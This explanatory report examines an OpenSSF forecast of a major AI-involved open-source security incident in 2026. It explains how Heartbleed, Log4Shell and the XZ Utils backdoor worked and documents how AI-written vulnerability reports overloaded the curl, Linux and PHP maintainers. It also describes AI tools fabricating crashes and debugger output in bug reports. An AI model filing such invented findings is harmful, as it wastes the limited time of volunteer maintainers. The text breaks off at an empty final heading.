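# The OpenSSF prediction of a major AI-driven attack on open source in 2026

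## What is open-source infrastructure, and how is it attacked?

At the start of 2026, Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), predicted a major security incident involving AI that year, on the scale of Heartbleed or Log4Shell. Heartbleed (2014) and Log4Shell (2021) were flaws in free software that a large part of the internet ran on.

Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, change and reuse. Open-source infrastructure is the part that other software and services run on, such as encryption libraries, programming languages and compression tools, along with the registries and build systems that distribute it. Each project has one or more maintainers, who review changes that other people propose and release new versions. Some maintainers earn a salary for this work, but many do it unpaid in their spare time.

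### How one package reaches millions of machines

A programmer who needs to compress a file or encrypt a connection seldom writes the code for it. Instead, they list an existing package as a dependency, which is software their program needs to work, and a tool downloads it from a package registry. Registries are public collections of packages, such as npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python and Maven Central for Java. The downloaded package usually has its own dependencies, so the tool downloads those too, and then their dependencies. As a result, a company can easily end up running code that none of its programmers chose or has heard of.

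Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026) puts downloads from four large registries at 9.8 trillion in 2025. About 8 trillion of these came from npm, which has 5.59 million packages. Sonatype runs Maven Central, so it can see who downloads from it. Most of those downloads are automatic, with build systems fetching the same packages repeatedly, and addresses belonging to the three largest cloud providers account for 86% of them. Download counts can therefore overstate danger, because one badly configured build system can produce thousands of downloads a day.

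### Two ways in

Some attackers look for accidental mistakes in code that is already widely used. A flaw that an attacker can use is called a vulnerability. An attacker who finds one in a popular package can attack the machines that run it without changing the package itself. Heartbleed and Log4Shell are examples of such flaws.

Other attackers plant malicious code in a package, which registries and update tools then deliver to users. They may steal a maintainer's password, publish a package whose name resembles a popular one, or become a maintainer themselves, as in the XZ Utils case below. These are supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they trust and install. Updating promptly protects people against accidental flaws, but in a supply-chain attack the update itself may infect them.

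### The life of a flaw

Accidental flaws tend to go unnoticed for years. The Heartbleed bug was in released software for two years before anyone reported it, and the Log4Shell bug for eight.

Researchers who find a vulnerability usually follow coordinated disclosure. They tell the maintainers privately, everyone involved keeps the flaw secret (under embargo) until a fix is ready, and the project then publishes the fix and a description of the flaw together. The researcher may also send a proof of concept, a small program that demonstrates the problem. In *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI*, Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson (2026) ask researchers to include one because it saves maintainers a lot of time. They also warn researchers to guard it, because attackers can quickly turn it into an exploit, a working method or program for attacking through the vulnerability. A vulnerability that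 attackers can use before a fix exists is called a zero-day.

Each published flaw gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, so that everyone can identify it the same way. Heartbleed, for example, is CVE-2014-0160. Many flaws also get a severity score out of 10, based on factors such as how hard the attack is, what access the attacker needs beforehand and whether a user has to click on something. The score doesn't reflect how many machines run the software. But Sonatype found that the US National Vulnerability Database, the usual source of these scores, had left 65% of open-source CVEs unscored.

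Publishing a fix shows attackers where the flaw was, so they can try to exploit it before operators update their machines. By then the maintainers have done most of their part. Vendors still have to put the corrected version into their products, and operators have to install it. Maintainers generally control neither step, which is a central point of OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026). The slowest operators can take years to update, and the flaw stays dangerous until someone updates or switches off the last affected machine.

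### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a library that encrypts connections for websites, mail servers and much else. Its heartbeat feature lets a computer check that the machine at the other end is still there by sending a short message, which the other machine sends back. The request also states the message's length, and OpenSSL did not compare the stated length with the real one. An attacker could therefore send a tiny message, give its length as 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever lay next to it in the server's memory. They could repeat this as often as they liked. The memory might contain passwords, private messages or the site's secret encryption keys, which an attacker could use to impersonate the site. According to *The Heartbleed Bug*, a page by the Finnish firm Codenomicon, one of the flaw's two discoverers, the attack left nothing unusual in a server's logs.

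Neel Mehta of Google found the flaw on 21 March 2014, and Google told the OpenSSL team on 1 April. Codenomicon found it independently on 2 April. Because two groups now knew about the flaw, the team decided to make it public and released the fix on 7 April. Cloudflare, Akamai and Facebook knew about the flaw in advance, but Cisco and the makers of the Linux system Ubuntu learned of it when the public did.

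Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues (2014), in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, estimated that 24–55% of the encrypted sites among the web's million most popular were vulnerable at first, including at least 44 of the top 100. The range is wide because many sites had installed the fix before anyone could scan them. In traffic recorded at four locations, they found no attacks before the disclosure, but the first attacks came less than a day after it. All of the 500 largest sites installed the fix within 48 hours. Almost two months later, 3% of the encrypted sites in the top million still had not installed it.

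Installing the fix did not protect keys that had already been stolen, so sites also had to replace their keys and the certificates that verify their identity. Dumitraș (2014) reports that three weeks after the disclosure, owners had still not reissued over 73% of the vulnerable certificates. The best-known victim was Community Health Systems, a US hospital chain. About a week after the disclosure, attackers used Heartbleed to steal security keys from it, and the breach exposed 4.5 million patients' records.

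### Log4Shell

Log4j is a Java library that records what a program is doing, such as user logins and errors. In 2013 its maintainers accepted a volunteer's addition that let Log4j replace certain expressions in a log entry with data from another server. But log entries often contain text typed by outsiders, such as usernames. An attacker could type an expression that pointed to their own server, and Log4j would fetch code from there and run it. Running commands on someone else's machine over a network is called remote code execution. It is worse than what Heartbleed allowed, because the attacker can take over the machine, not just read from it.

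The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), an official US inquiry. An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit behind Log4j, on 24 November 2021. Apache thought an embargo was impractical for such widely used software and worked on the fix in public. On 9 December, a Chinese security company posted a partly blacked-out picture of an exploit on the social network WeChat. The Board suspected, but could not confirm, that the company had worked out the flaw from a test version of the fix. Reports of attacks followed, and Apache brought the release forward to 10 December. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.0. Within five days, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempted attacks per second. By the end of the month, researchers had found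 further problems in Log4j that required three more releases.

Many organisations could not tell whether they had Log4j. Google counted more than 35,000 affected Java packages, over 8% of Maven Central, according to Security Affairs' *More than 35,000 Java packages impacted by Log4j flaw, Google warns*. Only about 7,000 of them used Log4j directly. The rest depended on it through other packages, often several steps away. One US federal department told the Board that it had spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks.

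By July 2022 the Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j. To its surprise, it found less exploitation than many experts had predicted, though it acknowledged that nobody collects complete figures. The scale of Log4Shell lay mainly in the enormous exposure and the frantic, expensive response, so a prediction of an incident "on the scale of Log4Shell" could come true without a catastrophe.

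### The Log4j that nobody updated

The Board also called Log4Shell an "endemic vulnerability" that would stay in systems for perhaps a decade or longer. That looks right nearly five years later, though some of the published figures are muddled. Open Source For You's *AI-Generated Threats Push Open Source Security To Breaking Point*, a report on a talk by Robinson, gives 619 million Log4j downloads in 2025, with 42 million vulnerable versions "still in use".

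The 42 million and 619 million figures both appear in Sonatype's 2026 report, but they should not be combined. Sonatype says that the 42 million vulnerable downloads were 13% of all Log4j downloads, which implies a total of about 323 million. Sonatype's earlier *Log4j in 2025* (2025) is consistent with this, reporting 299,643,258 downloads with most of the year gone, 13% of them vulnerable. The 619 million comes from a separate passage about affected Log4j files that are now end-of-life, or no longer maintained. Sonatype does not explain how this group can have more downloads than Log4j as a whole, so the two numbers presumably rest on different ways of counting. Dividing 42 million by 619 million gives a vulnerable share of about 7%, roughly half the share Sonatype reports. The phrase "in use" is also wrong, because these are downloads and one machine can make many.

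After that correction, about one in eight Log4j downloads still contained a well-known flaw for which a free fix had long been available. Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* (2025) gives rates of 8% to 29% for the ten countries with the most developers. It attributes this more to habit than to ignorance. A team sets a version number once and copies it from project to project, or the old version arrives inside another package and nobody feels responsible for it. Sonatype sells tools that block such downloads, so it benefits from alarm about them, but it also operates Maven Central and has the records.

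### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. Lasse Collin had maintained it since the 2000s, more or less alone by 2021. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs what happened next from public emails and code changes.

In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent in a small, harmless improvement, and then several more. The following April strangers began to complain on the project's mailing list. A "Jigar Kumar" said that patches sat there for years, and a "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained one of the versions. Collin answered in June 2022 that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that "this is an unpaid hobby project". He added that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Ens replied that he was sorry to hear it and suggested that Collin hand the project over. The complainers'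 email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data, so these people were probably invented to wear Collin down. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 they built their first release.

Almost a year later, on 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added a backdoor, a hidden way into a system, disguised as files for testing the software. Reviewers rarely look closely at such files, which are full of unreadable data. The instructions that activated the backdoor were in the packaged download but not in the public source code. The backdoor targeted SSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely. SSH does not use XZ, but Debian, Fedora and some other Linux systems had modified SSH in a way that indirectly loaded part of XZ. On those systems, the backdoor took over a step in checking login keys, so anyone with the attacker's secret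 key could run any command without logging in.

The XZ backdoor was discovered by luck. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, describes failed SSH logins that took 0.8 seconds instead of the earlier 0.3. Andres Freund, a programmer and by his own account not a security researcher, traced the delay to XZ, warned the Linux distributors on 28 March and published his findings the next day. By then the backdoor had reached mostly pre-release versions of Linux. Within a few more months, it might have reached a great many working servers. Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024) points out that the attacker's aim remains unknown because nobody saw the backdoor used.

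XZ is therefore an odd comparison, because the harm it is known for only nearly happened. It has had lingering effects, though mild ones. In August 2025, Binarly's *Persistent Risk* (2025) reported that more than 35 ready-made software bundles on Docker Hub, a public site for sharing them, still contained the backdoor, which only someone with the attacker's key could use.

### What OpenSSF is

OpenSSF, Robinson's employer, is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that houses many open-source projects. OpenSSF's members, largely technology companies, fund it through dues. Some sell security products, including Sonatype, whose co-founder Brian Fox told InfoQ that he sits on OpenSSF's governing board. OpenSSF writes guides, runs free courses on secure programming, supports the development of security tools and gives some money to technical projects. It also advises governments on laws that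 affect open source.

The OpenSSF has no authority over open-source projects. They belong to their maintainers, who can ignore its advice, and it cannot make a company install an update. Its influence depends on persuasion and its members' money, and public alarm helps with both. That is a reason to check Robinson's warning against other evidence, though he hears from many maintainers and would be among the first to know if they were in trouble.

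## What exactly did Christopher Robinson predict?

Robinson made the prediction in an interview with TFiR, a technology news site, for a series of forecasts about the year ahead. In TFiR's *Why 2026 Will Bring AI-Orchestrated Breaches and a Global Compliance Wave*, he said he feared "some type of major Heartbleed- or Log4Shell-style incident that involves AI technologies" in 2026. He argued that criminals get the same productivity benefits from AI as companies do, and he doubted that defenders could keep pace with tools that adjust automatically.

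Robinson gave no probability and did not explain what would count as "major". The term "AI-orchestrated" is TFiR's and implies that AI would plan and run the attack. Robinson said only that the incident would involve AI.

### The version from KubeCon

Techzine's *Why open source faces its biggest security threat in 2026* reported a bolder version after KubeCon Europe, a large conference on the software that runs cloud services. It said Robinson had predicted a major AI-driven cyberattack on open-source infrastructure and stood by the prediction at the conference, even though the attack had not happened yet.

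Techzine's version of the prediction describes a "cyberattack" driven by AI, rather than the "incident" in the TFiR interview. It also explicitly names open source as the target, which Robinson had implied in the interview by mentioning Heartbleed and Log4Shell. Techzine describes more methods of attack, too. Attackers might plant malicious packages to steal developers' passwords, use AI to find zero-days, or wear maintainers down until they accept malicious code. Unlike Heartbleed and Log4Shell, most of these would be supply-chain attacks.

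Techzine never quotes Robinson directly, so this wording is the reporter's. That matters most near the end, where Techzine writes that he is predicting an "inevitability" and, a sentence later, that a major incident is "statistically likely" before the end of 2026. Those are different claims, and Techzine gives no statistics for either. Robinson's own word was "fear", so it would be unfair to hold him to "inevitability".

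Robinson's quoted remarks from the conference are mostly about maintainers' workload. He told theCUBE, a video channel, that he was afraid of a side effect of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which obliges manufacturers to deal with vulnerabilities in their products. He imagined a thousand manufacturers, with "billions of euros on the line", using AI to write nearly identical patches and sending them all to the same maintainer. Open Source For You quotes him as saying that attackers' tools have "infinite patience" while humans have to sleep. Techzine seems to be the only source for the claim that he stood by the prediction.

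### Dates and job titles

KubeCon Europe took place in Amsterdam in late March 2026. SiliconANGLE's *AI-generated bug reports are turning into a nightmare for open-source maintainers* (2026), which covers the interview with theCUBE, came out on 27 March, and Efficiently Connected's *KubeCon + CloudNativeCon Europe 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) followed on 30 March. The Techzine article is undated but was online by 10 May, and the Open Source For You article was online by 12 May. Anyone who places Robinson's remarks at "KubeCon in May" has probably confused the conference's date with that of the later coverage. OpenSSF's *Bridges of Prague* (2026) mentions a different conference, Open Source Summit North America, that took place in May.

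Robinson's job title also varies between sources. TFiR's predictions interview calls him OpenSSF's chief security architect, Techzine calls him its chief technology officer (CTO), and Open Source For You calls him both. In Sonatype's *Defending Open Source in the Age of AI*, an interview recorded after the Black Hat security conference in August, he clarified that he is CTO of OpenSSF and chief security architect of its parent, the Linux Foundation. He is also CTO of Akrites, a new Linux Foundation project that checks vulnerability reports and passes them to maintainers. The October programme of Open Source Summit Europe still listed him under his old title, OpenSSF's chief security architect.

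### The argument

Techzine's account of Robinson's reasoning comes down to this:

1. The best AI models are getting faster and more capable, including at finding and exploiting zero-days.
2. Attackers have plenty of money and strong incentives, and some of them work for governments.
3. Maintainers are overwhelmed, and many are volunteers with no security budget.
4. So a major AI-driven attack on open-source infrastructure is likely before the end of 2026.

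Someone could accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion. Defenders can use the same models, so better models help attackers on balance only if attackers use them sooner or if fixes reach users too slowly. The premise about maintainers also supports the conclusion less than it seems to. Overwork can delay a fix or let a malicious change through, but an incident reaches the size of Log4Shell only if the affected software is used nearly everywhere. XZ Utils had both a tired maintainer and a very large number of users, but many struggling projects have few users. The premises also give no particular reason to expect the attack in 2026, since they could all hold for years before anything on that scale happened.

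The argument also changed during the year. In the TFiR predictions interview, Robinson talked about attacks that adapt faster than defenders and did not mention overworked maintainers. By the summer he had a third version, which seems the strongest because it identifies a specific weakness in how people handle flaws. In TFiR's *AI Finds Open Source Vulnerabilities in Hours*, he said that once a public model finds a flaw, somebody else may be able to find it within hours. Hundreds of organisations were scanning the same packages without telling each other.

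Independent discoveries of the same flaw threaten coordinated disclosure. A second discovery of Heartbleed led the OpenSSL team to publish early. If AI makes such coincidences routine, embargoes become much harder to keep, and an attacker may find the flaw while the maintainers are still working on it.

(TFiR's written summary of the summer interview dates the improvement in AI-generated reports to early 2025. That is a year too early. Robinson said "this year", and he told Sonatype that the change came around February.)

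Robinson sounded calmer in August. He compared the flood of AI reports to the early days of fuzzing, a technique that feeds a program many odd inputs to see what breaks it. About eight years earlier, people had started sending projects 700-page fuzzing reports, and "everybody thought it was the end of the world and it wasn't". He still warned in the same interview of an "oncoming wave that's going to hit us all", but he evidently expected open source to survive it.

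### Human error, and AI for defenders

Robinson's second prediction for 2026 was that human error would remain the leading cause of data breaches. He based this on Verizon's annual breach report, where he said the human factor is consistently the most cited root cause. He contrasted people making mistakes or lacking training and tools with "some sexy or exotic zero-day problem".

The two predictions are compatible. The one about human error concerns what causes most breaches, and a single enormous incident would barely change that count. An attack could also involve both AI and human error, since an attacker might use AI to trick a maintainer into giving up a password. But a year full of ordinary breaches through stolen passwords would support only the prediction about human error.

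He also expected AI to help defenders, so his prediction was about which side would gain more from it in the short run. He pointed to the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that OpenSSF worked on with DARPA, the US military's research agency. AI tools there had high success rates at finding vulnerabilities and writing fixes for them, and Robinson considered the fixes far more useful than the findings alone. In TFiR's *AI Code Floods Open Source*, an interview about a free security tool that KubeCon's organisers and OpenSSF were offering to their projects, he conceded that AI was "a really bad word" among maintainers, but he wanted to show them that it could suggest patches and review their code.

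### After October

On 7 October, Robinson and a colleague spoke at Open Source Summit Europe in Prague about maintainers overwhelmed by automated reports and shifting attention from easily produced "findings" to validated "fixes". PHP2Shell, an emergency over two flaws in the programming language PHP, followed two weeks later.

Robinson does not seem to have said publicly whether this was the incident he had feared. In November, OpenSSF (2026) issued a statement at an event held alongside KubeCon North America in Salt Lake City. In it, Laura Guazzelli, an OpenSSF security architect, said that the new way of developing software had "collapsed the window between bug discovery and automated attack". That is close to Robinson's summer argument, but she was describing a trend and did not say that any prediction had come true. Robinson appeared that month on an InfoQ podcast, *Getting CRA Compliant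 Hardens the Code*, introduced as a discussion of supply-chain security "amid multiple security incidents".

### Two readings and a checklist

How far the prediction has come true depends on what "involves AI technologies" means. On the weak reading, Robinson predicted a very large incident in which AI plays some part. It would be enough that someone used AI to find the vulnerability or make it exploitable, whoever later uses it. PHP2Shell is such a vulnerability. Tredger (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call* that researchers had suspected a flaw since 2024 but could not work out how to exploit it until they used AI.

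The weak reading might also cover a disastrous bug in AI-written code or a break-in through a popular AI tool, since both would involve AI. Robinson told Sonatype that his field has "only three problems with AI": writing secure software with it, securing software with it, and securing AI systems themselves.

On the strong reading, he predicted a large AI-driven attack, in which AI does a substantial part of the attacker's work. Techzine's wording requires this reading. The TFiR interview gives it some support, because Robinson explained his prediction by talking about "the bad guys" and about tools that adjust faster than defenders can. But the prediction as he worded it fits the weak reading, and his two examples, both accidental flaws, count against the strong one.

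| | Weak reading | Strong reading |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The incident becomes public in 2026 | The attack takes place in 2026 |
| Scale | Exposure and emergency work comparable to Heartbleed or Log4Shell | An attack that reaches victims on a comparable scale |
| Target | Open-source infrastructure | Open-source infrastructure |
| Role of AI | Any important part, including finding the flaw | A substantial part of the attacker's work |
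| Actual harm | Not essential | Confirmed and widespread |

The easiest way to judge scale is to compare an attack with the original incidents, each of which exposed a large part of the internet through a single flaw. A series of smaller compromises would not match that scale, even if together they did more damage. The XZ backdoor would not match it either, because it never spread far.

How much harm to require is less obvious. Attackers seem to have exploited Log4Shell less than many people feared, so requiring mass damage might rule out one of Robinson's own examples. The weak reading therefore does not require mass damage, though an event must have victims to count as an attack.

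The role of AI may be the hardest item to check, because code that a model wrote for an attacker can look much like code the attacker wrote by hand. Investigators may never learn which it was, and the best evidence is often in the AI company's records. An incident could therefore satisfy the strong reading without anyone being able to prove it.

### The Log4j that was "overdue" in 2024

OpenSSF has made this kind of forecast before. In its predictions for 2024, Omkhar Arasaratnam, then its general manager, wrote that "the next Log4j is coming soon". He thought another such vulnerability was overdue and saw a "high probability of another major attack in the coming year".

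"Overdue" is a weak argument because, if huge flaws come to light more or less at random, a quiet spell does not make the next one more likely. The growing amount of code, and the old flaws piling up in it, could be a reason to expect a higher risk every year, but not in 2024 especially. The XZ backdoor was discovered in 2024. A generous judge might count it as a hit, but it caused nothing like the Log4Shell emergency, so the forecast's main claim is better judged a near miss.

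If Heartbleed and Log4Shell are the only two events of their size in the twelve years from 2014 to 2025, the chance of one in any given year is about one in six. A stricter or looser definition of "major" would change that figure. A forecaster who predicted another Log4Shell every year would be wrong most years but would eventually seem prescient.

On the weak reading, Robinson's condition that the incident involve AI makes his forecast only a little more daring. So many security researchers used AI in 2026 that any huge flaw found that year had a good chance of qualifying. Predictions about AI were also common. Sabin (2026) reported in early January, in the Axios newsletter *Future of Cybersecurity*, that the vast majority of readers' predictions for the year were about AI. Nick Schneider, chief executive of the security company Arctic Wolf, expected "AI-orchestrated operations that can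 adapt in real time", which closely resembles Robinson's worry about tools that adjust automatically.

Other forecasters made predictions that were easier to prove wrong. Forrester said in *Predictions 2026* that a company's use of AI agents would cause a public breach and that employees would lose their jobs over it. David Wheeler, a Linux Foundation security expert, made an even bolder prediction in OpenSSF's 2024 list. Registries and code-hosting sites were starting to require a second login step in addition to a password, and he predicted that cases of attackers inserting malicious code through maintainers' accounts would fall "by orders of magnitude".

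The collapse in npm account takeovers did not last, if it happened at all. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Malware in Open Source Ecosystems Becomes Largest Threat to Supply Chains* cites a finding by the security company Endor Labs that 92% of npm account takeovers occurred in 2025. Endor Labs sells protection against such attacks, and better detection may explain part of the rise, but the finding is hard to reconcile with a lasting collapse. Wheeler's forecast was still the more useful one to publish, because he named a cause and a quantity that others could check.

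## Why are open-source maintainers overwhelmed?

Robinson's premise about maintainers is easier to check than his others because several maintainers publish figures on their workload. Their main new burden in 2026 was vulnerability reports written with AI. A model can write a report in minutes, but someone who knows the code then has to work out whether the flaw is real, new and serious, which maintainers call triage.

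### What happens to a report

The best-documented case is curl, a free tool and library for transferring data over networks. In *The pressure*, its founder, Daniel Stenberg (2026), estimates that curl has perhaps thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and much else. He works on curl full-time, but in 2025 he wrote that his six colleagues on the security team did not, and might have only three hours a week for it.

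*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how the curl team handles a security report. The report arrives privately, and on average someone replies within an hour. Several members then read the code, try to reproduce the problem and question the reporter, which takes hours to days. Most reports end here, because the flaw is not real or is an ordinary bug that no attacker could use. For the rest, the team agrees with the reporter on the flaw's severity, writes a fix, identifies the versions that contain the flaw, and writes an advisory, the public description that accompanies the CVE number.

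Estimates of how long it takes to handle a report are fairly consistent, though none is a timed measurement. Techzine's article on Robinson gives two to eight hours for an unstructured AI-written report. The guide he co-wrote with Aniszczyk and colleagues gives one to eight hours for any report. Stenberg wrote in 2025 that each report took three or four people half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total.

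At two to eight hours each, 100 reports take one person 200 to 800 hours, or 5 to 20 full working weeks. Maintainers can spend much of that time on flaws that do not exist. Greg Kroah-Hartman maintains the stable versions of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Techzine reports his example of a leading AI model that flagged 30 vulnerabilities, only four of them genuine. Checking all 30 would take 60 to 240 hours, or 15 to 60 hours per genuine flaw.

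The actual time spent may have been lower, because a maintainer can often dismiss a bad report in minutes. Stenberg wrote in an earlier post that long, good-looking reports took more time: "The better crap we get, the worse the problem gets." AI made such reports easy to produce, so maintainers could no longer rely on clumsiness to identify a bad report.

The person who runs an AI tool does almost none of the checking of its findings. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), the slides for a talk in October, quotes an example from the security company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000 in labour, about 400 times the price of the scan, not including any fixes. A company that scans its own software has to weigh both costs, but a stranger who scans an open-source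 project pays only for the scan and leaves the reviewing and fixing to the maintainers.

### The end of curl's bug bounty

From April 2019 curl ran a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting real vulnerabilities. It worked well for years, paying a little over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. More than 15% of the reports described a real vulnerability, but in 2025 that share fell below 5%.

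Many of the bad reports were "slop", the maintainers' word for worthless AI output. In his slides, Stenberg dissects one that described a crash that never happened, blamed it on a nonexistent function, and included invented output from a debugging tool. He wrote that dealing with such reports took "a serious mental toll". In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) announced that the payments would stop on 31 January, which he hoped would remove the incentive to make up flaws.

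In 2025, curl was an unusually bad case. HackerOne, the platform that handled its reports, found that report volumes at other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, had stayed mostly flat or fallen slightly. Stenberg suspected that money was a large part of the explanation, but he could not say why curl suffered more than other projects that paid.

### The reports get better

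Stenberg announced that curl would return to HackerOne on 1 March after a month on another platform, still without rewards. The slop had almost gone, but curl was receiving more reports than ever. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. The share of confirmed vulnerabilities was back to 15–16%, and many more of the other reports described genuine bugs. Almost all the reports showed signs of AI use.

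Ending the bounty may have driven away people who invented flaws, but it cannot explain the whole improvement. Maintainers of 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and Git, told Stenberg that they saw the same trend. The informal social media poll may have attracted mainly people with something to complain about, but Kroah-Hartman had also described this trend at KubeCon in March. According to SiliconANGLE, he said that the kernel's AI-generated reports were now "real" and that maintainers of other core projects were all getting them.

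In an August talk on the kernel's experience with language models, Kroah-Hartman estimated that a quarter to a third of even the best models' findings are false, according to Samuel's French summary, *L'efficacité des LLMs pour la recherche de vulnérabilités* (2026). That is far better than 26 out of 30. The table shows how much time the difference saves if every report takes Robinson's two to eight hours.

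| Findings | Share that are real | Checking time per real finding |
|---|---|---|
| curl, 2025 | Under 5% | More than 40–160 hours |
| Kroah-Hartman's 30 | 13% | 15–60 hours |
| curl, April 2026 | 15–16% | About 13–53 hours |
| Best models, August 2026 | 67–75% | About 3–12 hours |

The curl rows count only vulnerabilities, while Kroah-Hartman's August estimate seems to count any real bug, so the table makes the improvement look larger than it was. Still, each real finding took much less work to check than before, and maintainers were overwhelmed by the number of real findings.

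One Thursday in May, curl received 18 reports within 24 hours, which would have been two months' worth two years earlier, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, reported about 10 a day for several days in October. At Robinson's rate, 10 reports a day would take 20 to 80 hours of work daily. A team of seven, most of them part-time, could not keep that up, so they presumably dealt with many reports faster.

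The kernel's figures rose steeply too. The Russian-language article *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026) describes a chart that Kroah-Hartman published in August. Linux versions 6.9 to 6.19 fixed an average of about 500 flaws with CVE numbers per version. Version 7.0 fixed more than 1,000 and version 7.2 more than 1,500. That meant three times as many fixes to write, review and describe, though Linux had not necessarily become three times as dangerous, because the fixes were often to old mistakes. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* quotes maintainers as "completely overwhelmed".

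### Why valid reports can be the heavier burden

After confirming that a report is valid, maintainers still have to fix the problem, work out which versions it affects, write an advisory and publish a release, whereas a false report needs no more work once someone has refuted it. According to Stenberg's slides, the fix is usually quick, but assessing an issue takes hours to days, and better reports take longer.

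Maintainers also cannot ignore valid reports in good conscience. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) argues that leaving a real vulnerability unfixed because AI found it would betray curl's users, though people who dislike AI often advise him to ignore such reports. For example, in September a researcher at Anthropic reported a flaw that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. It was curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023, and the team brought its next release forward by two weeks to fix it.

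Most valid reports are much less important. In November, *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) described the results of a free Anthropic scanning service that curl had joined. A single email reported 45 vulnerabilities. The maintainers agreed that five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs. The last report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

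Of the 45 reports, 41 identified something worth fixing, which is excellent by the usual standard. But they also added to the team's work, and 11 of the 41 problems were still unfixed almost two weeks later. Many were theoretical problems that no user had ever run into. Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

However, maintainers can't easily dismiss minor vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that if a project refuses to give a real vulnerability a CVE number, the reporter can appeal and somebody else will assign one. Fixes also lead to more reports, because as soon as curl announces a set of flaws, researchers feed them to their models to look for similar mistakes nearby.

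Duplicate reports add to the workload because maintainers must read each one closely enough to recognise it as a duplicate. Kroah-Hartman often receives near-identical reports almost simultaneously, and he suspects that AI services pass one user's discovery on to others. The uncoordinated scanning that Robinson described is a simpler explanation.

By May, Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on security reports. He already worked about 50 hours a week, and his wife raised concerns about his hours for the first time. In July the team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg said the maintainers felt relief within days and went back to reviewing new features and improving the documentation. He knew of no harm from the pause, but said it was too early to be sure. A project can evidently stop taking reports for a while, but the flaws stay in the code and attackers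 can keep looking for them.

The flood may also be temporary. Kroah-Hartman expects about 18 busy months and, like Robinson, compares it to the arrival of fuzzing. In November, Linux creator Linus Torvalds thought the number of AI-prompted kernel patches might have peaked, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). Stenberg wrote in October that he expected no decrease for at least several months.

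### The PHP team's figures

PHP has a security team of volunteers and paid contractors. On 14 October, a week before the PHP2Shell emergency, the team described its work in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026). Daubois counts 15 CVEs published since 1 July and 106 reports closed in the same period because they were duplicates, did not reproduce or did not describe a vulnerability.

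If each CVE came from one report, about one report in eight was a new vulnerability. At two to eight hours each, the 121 reports would have taken 16 to 65 hours a week over the 15 weeks. This estimate excludes a backlog that Daubois acknowledges but does not quantify. His post repeatedly asks companies for sponsorship, so he had a reason to emphasise the load, but the counts are small compared with curl's.

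A member of the team reads every report, tries to reproduce the problem and compares it with a written policy on what counts as a vulnerability. The team tests on whichever operating systems the report calls for, using builds of PHP that detect memory errors. It also has access to Daybreak Red, an OpenAI service restricted to approved defenders. The service follows a proof of concept through PHP's code to see whether the claimed damage is possible. It also groups reports with the same underlying cause and suggests which to read first.

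AI has made triage more manageable for PHP, but people still make every decision, set the severity and write or review every patch. False reports also still take time. Even with AI's help, Daubois writes, ruling out a crash that does not reproduce takes as long as confirming a real bug.

Reports of bugs that aren't vulnerabilities also create work. Barron (2026), in *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team*, announced in September that the PHP Foundation, which pays some of PHP's developers, had temporarily hired someone to handle these reports. Fixing the bugs improves PHP and stops other people from reporting them.

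### Who pays for the work

Funding for this work is very uneven. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) summarises a paper for the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computing professionals. The Linux Foundation took in $292 million in 2024. The Apache Software Foundation, which is responsible for Log4j, took in $2.4 million, less than 1% as much. A foundation's income affects how much help a project can buy, but it is a poor guide to what any one maintainer earns.

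No company or foundation owns curl, and support contracts pay for some of its developers. During the July pause, Stenberg promised to keep helping customers with contracts. He thought this might persuade worried companies to buy one, but none did. In May he had said he was jealous of projects that once "shipped a horrible bug" and then received enough money to hire staff.

The ACM paper also notes that open source is governed project by project, which makes it hard to collect figures on AI's effects across all of it. The evidence that maintainers are burning out therefore comes largely from individual accounts, and people who are struggling have more reason to write one. The accounts from curl, Linux and PHP also come from famous projects with at least some paid developers. An unpaid maintainer working alone has less help but may also receive fewer reports, since researchers gain more credit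 for finding a flaw in a famous project.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

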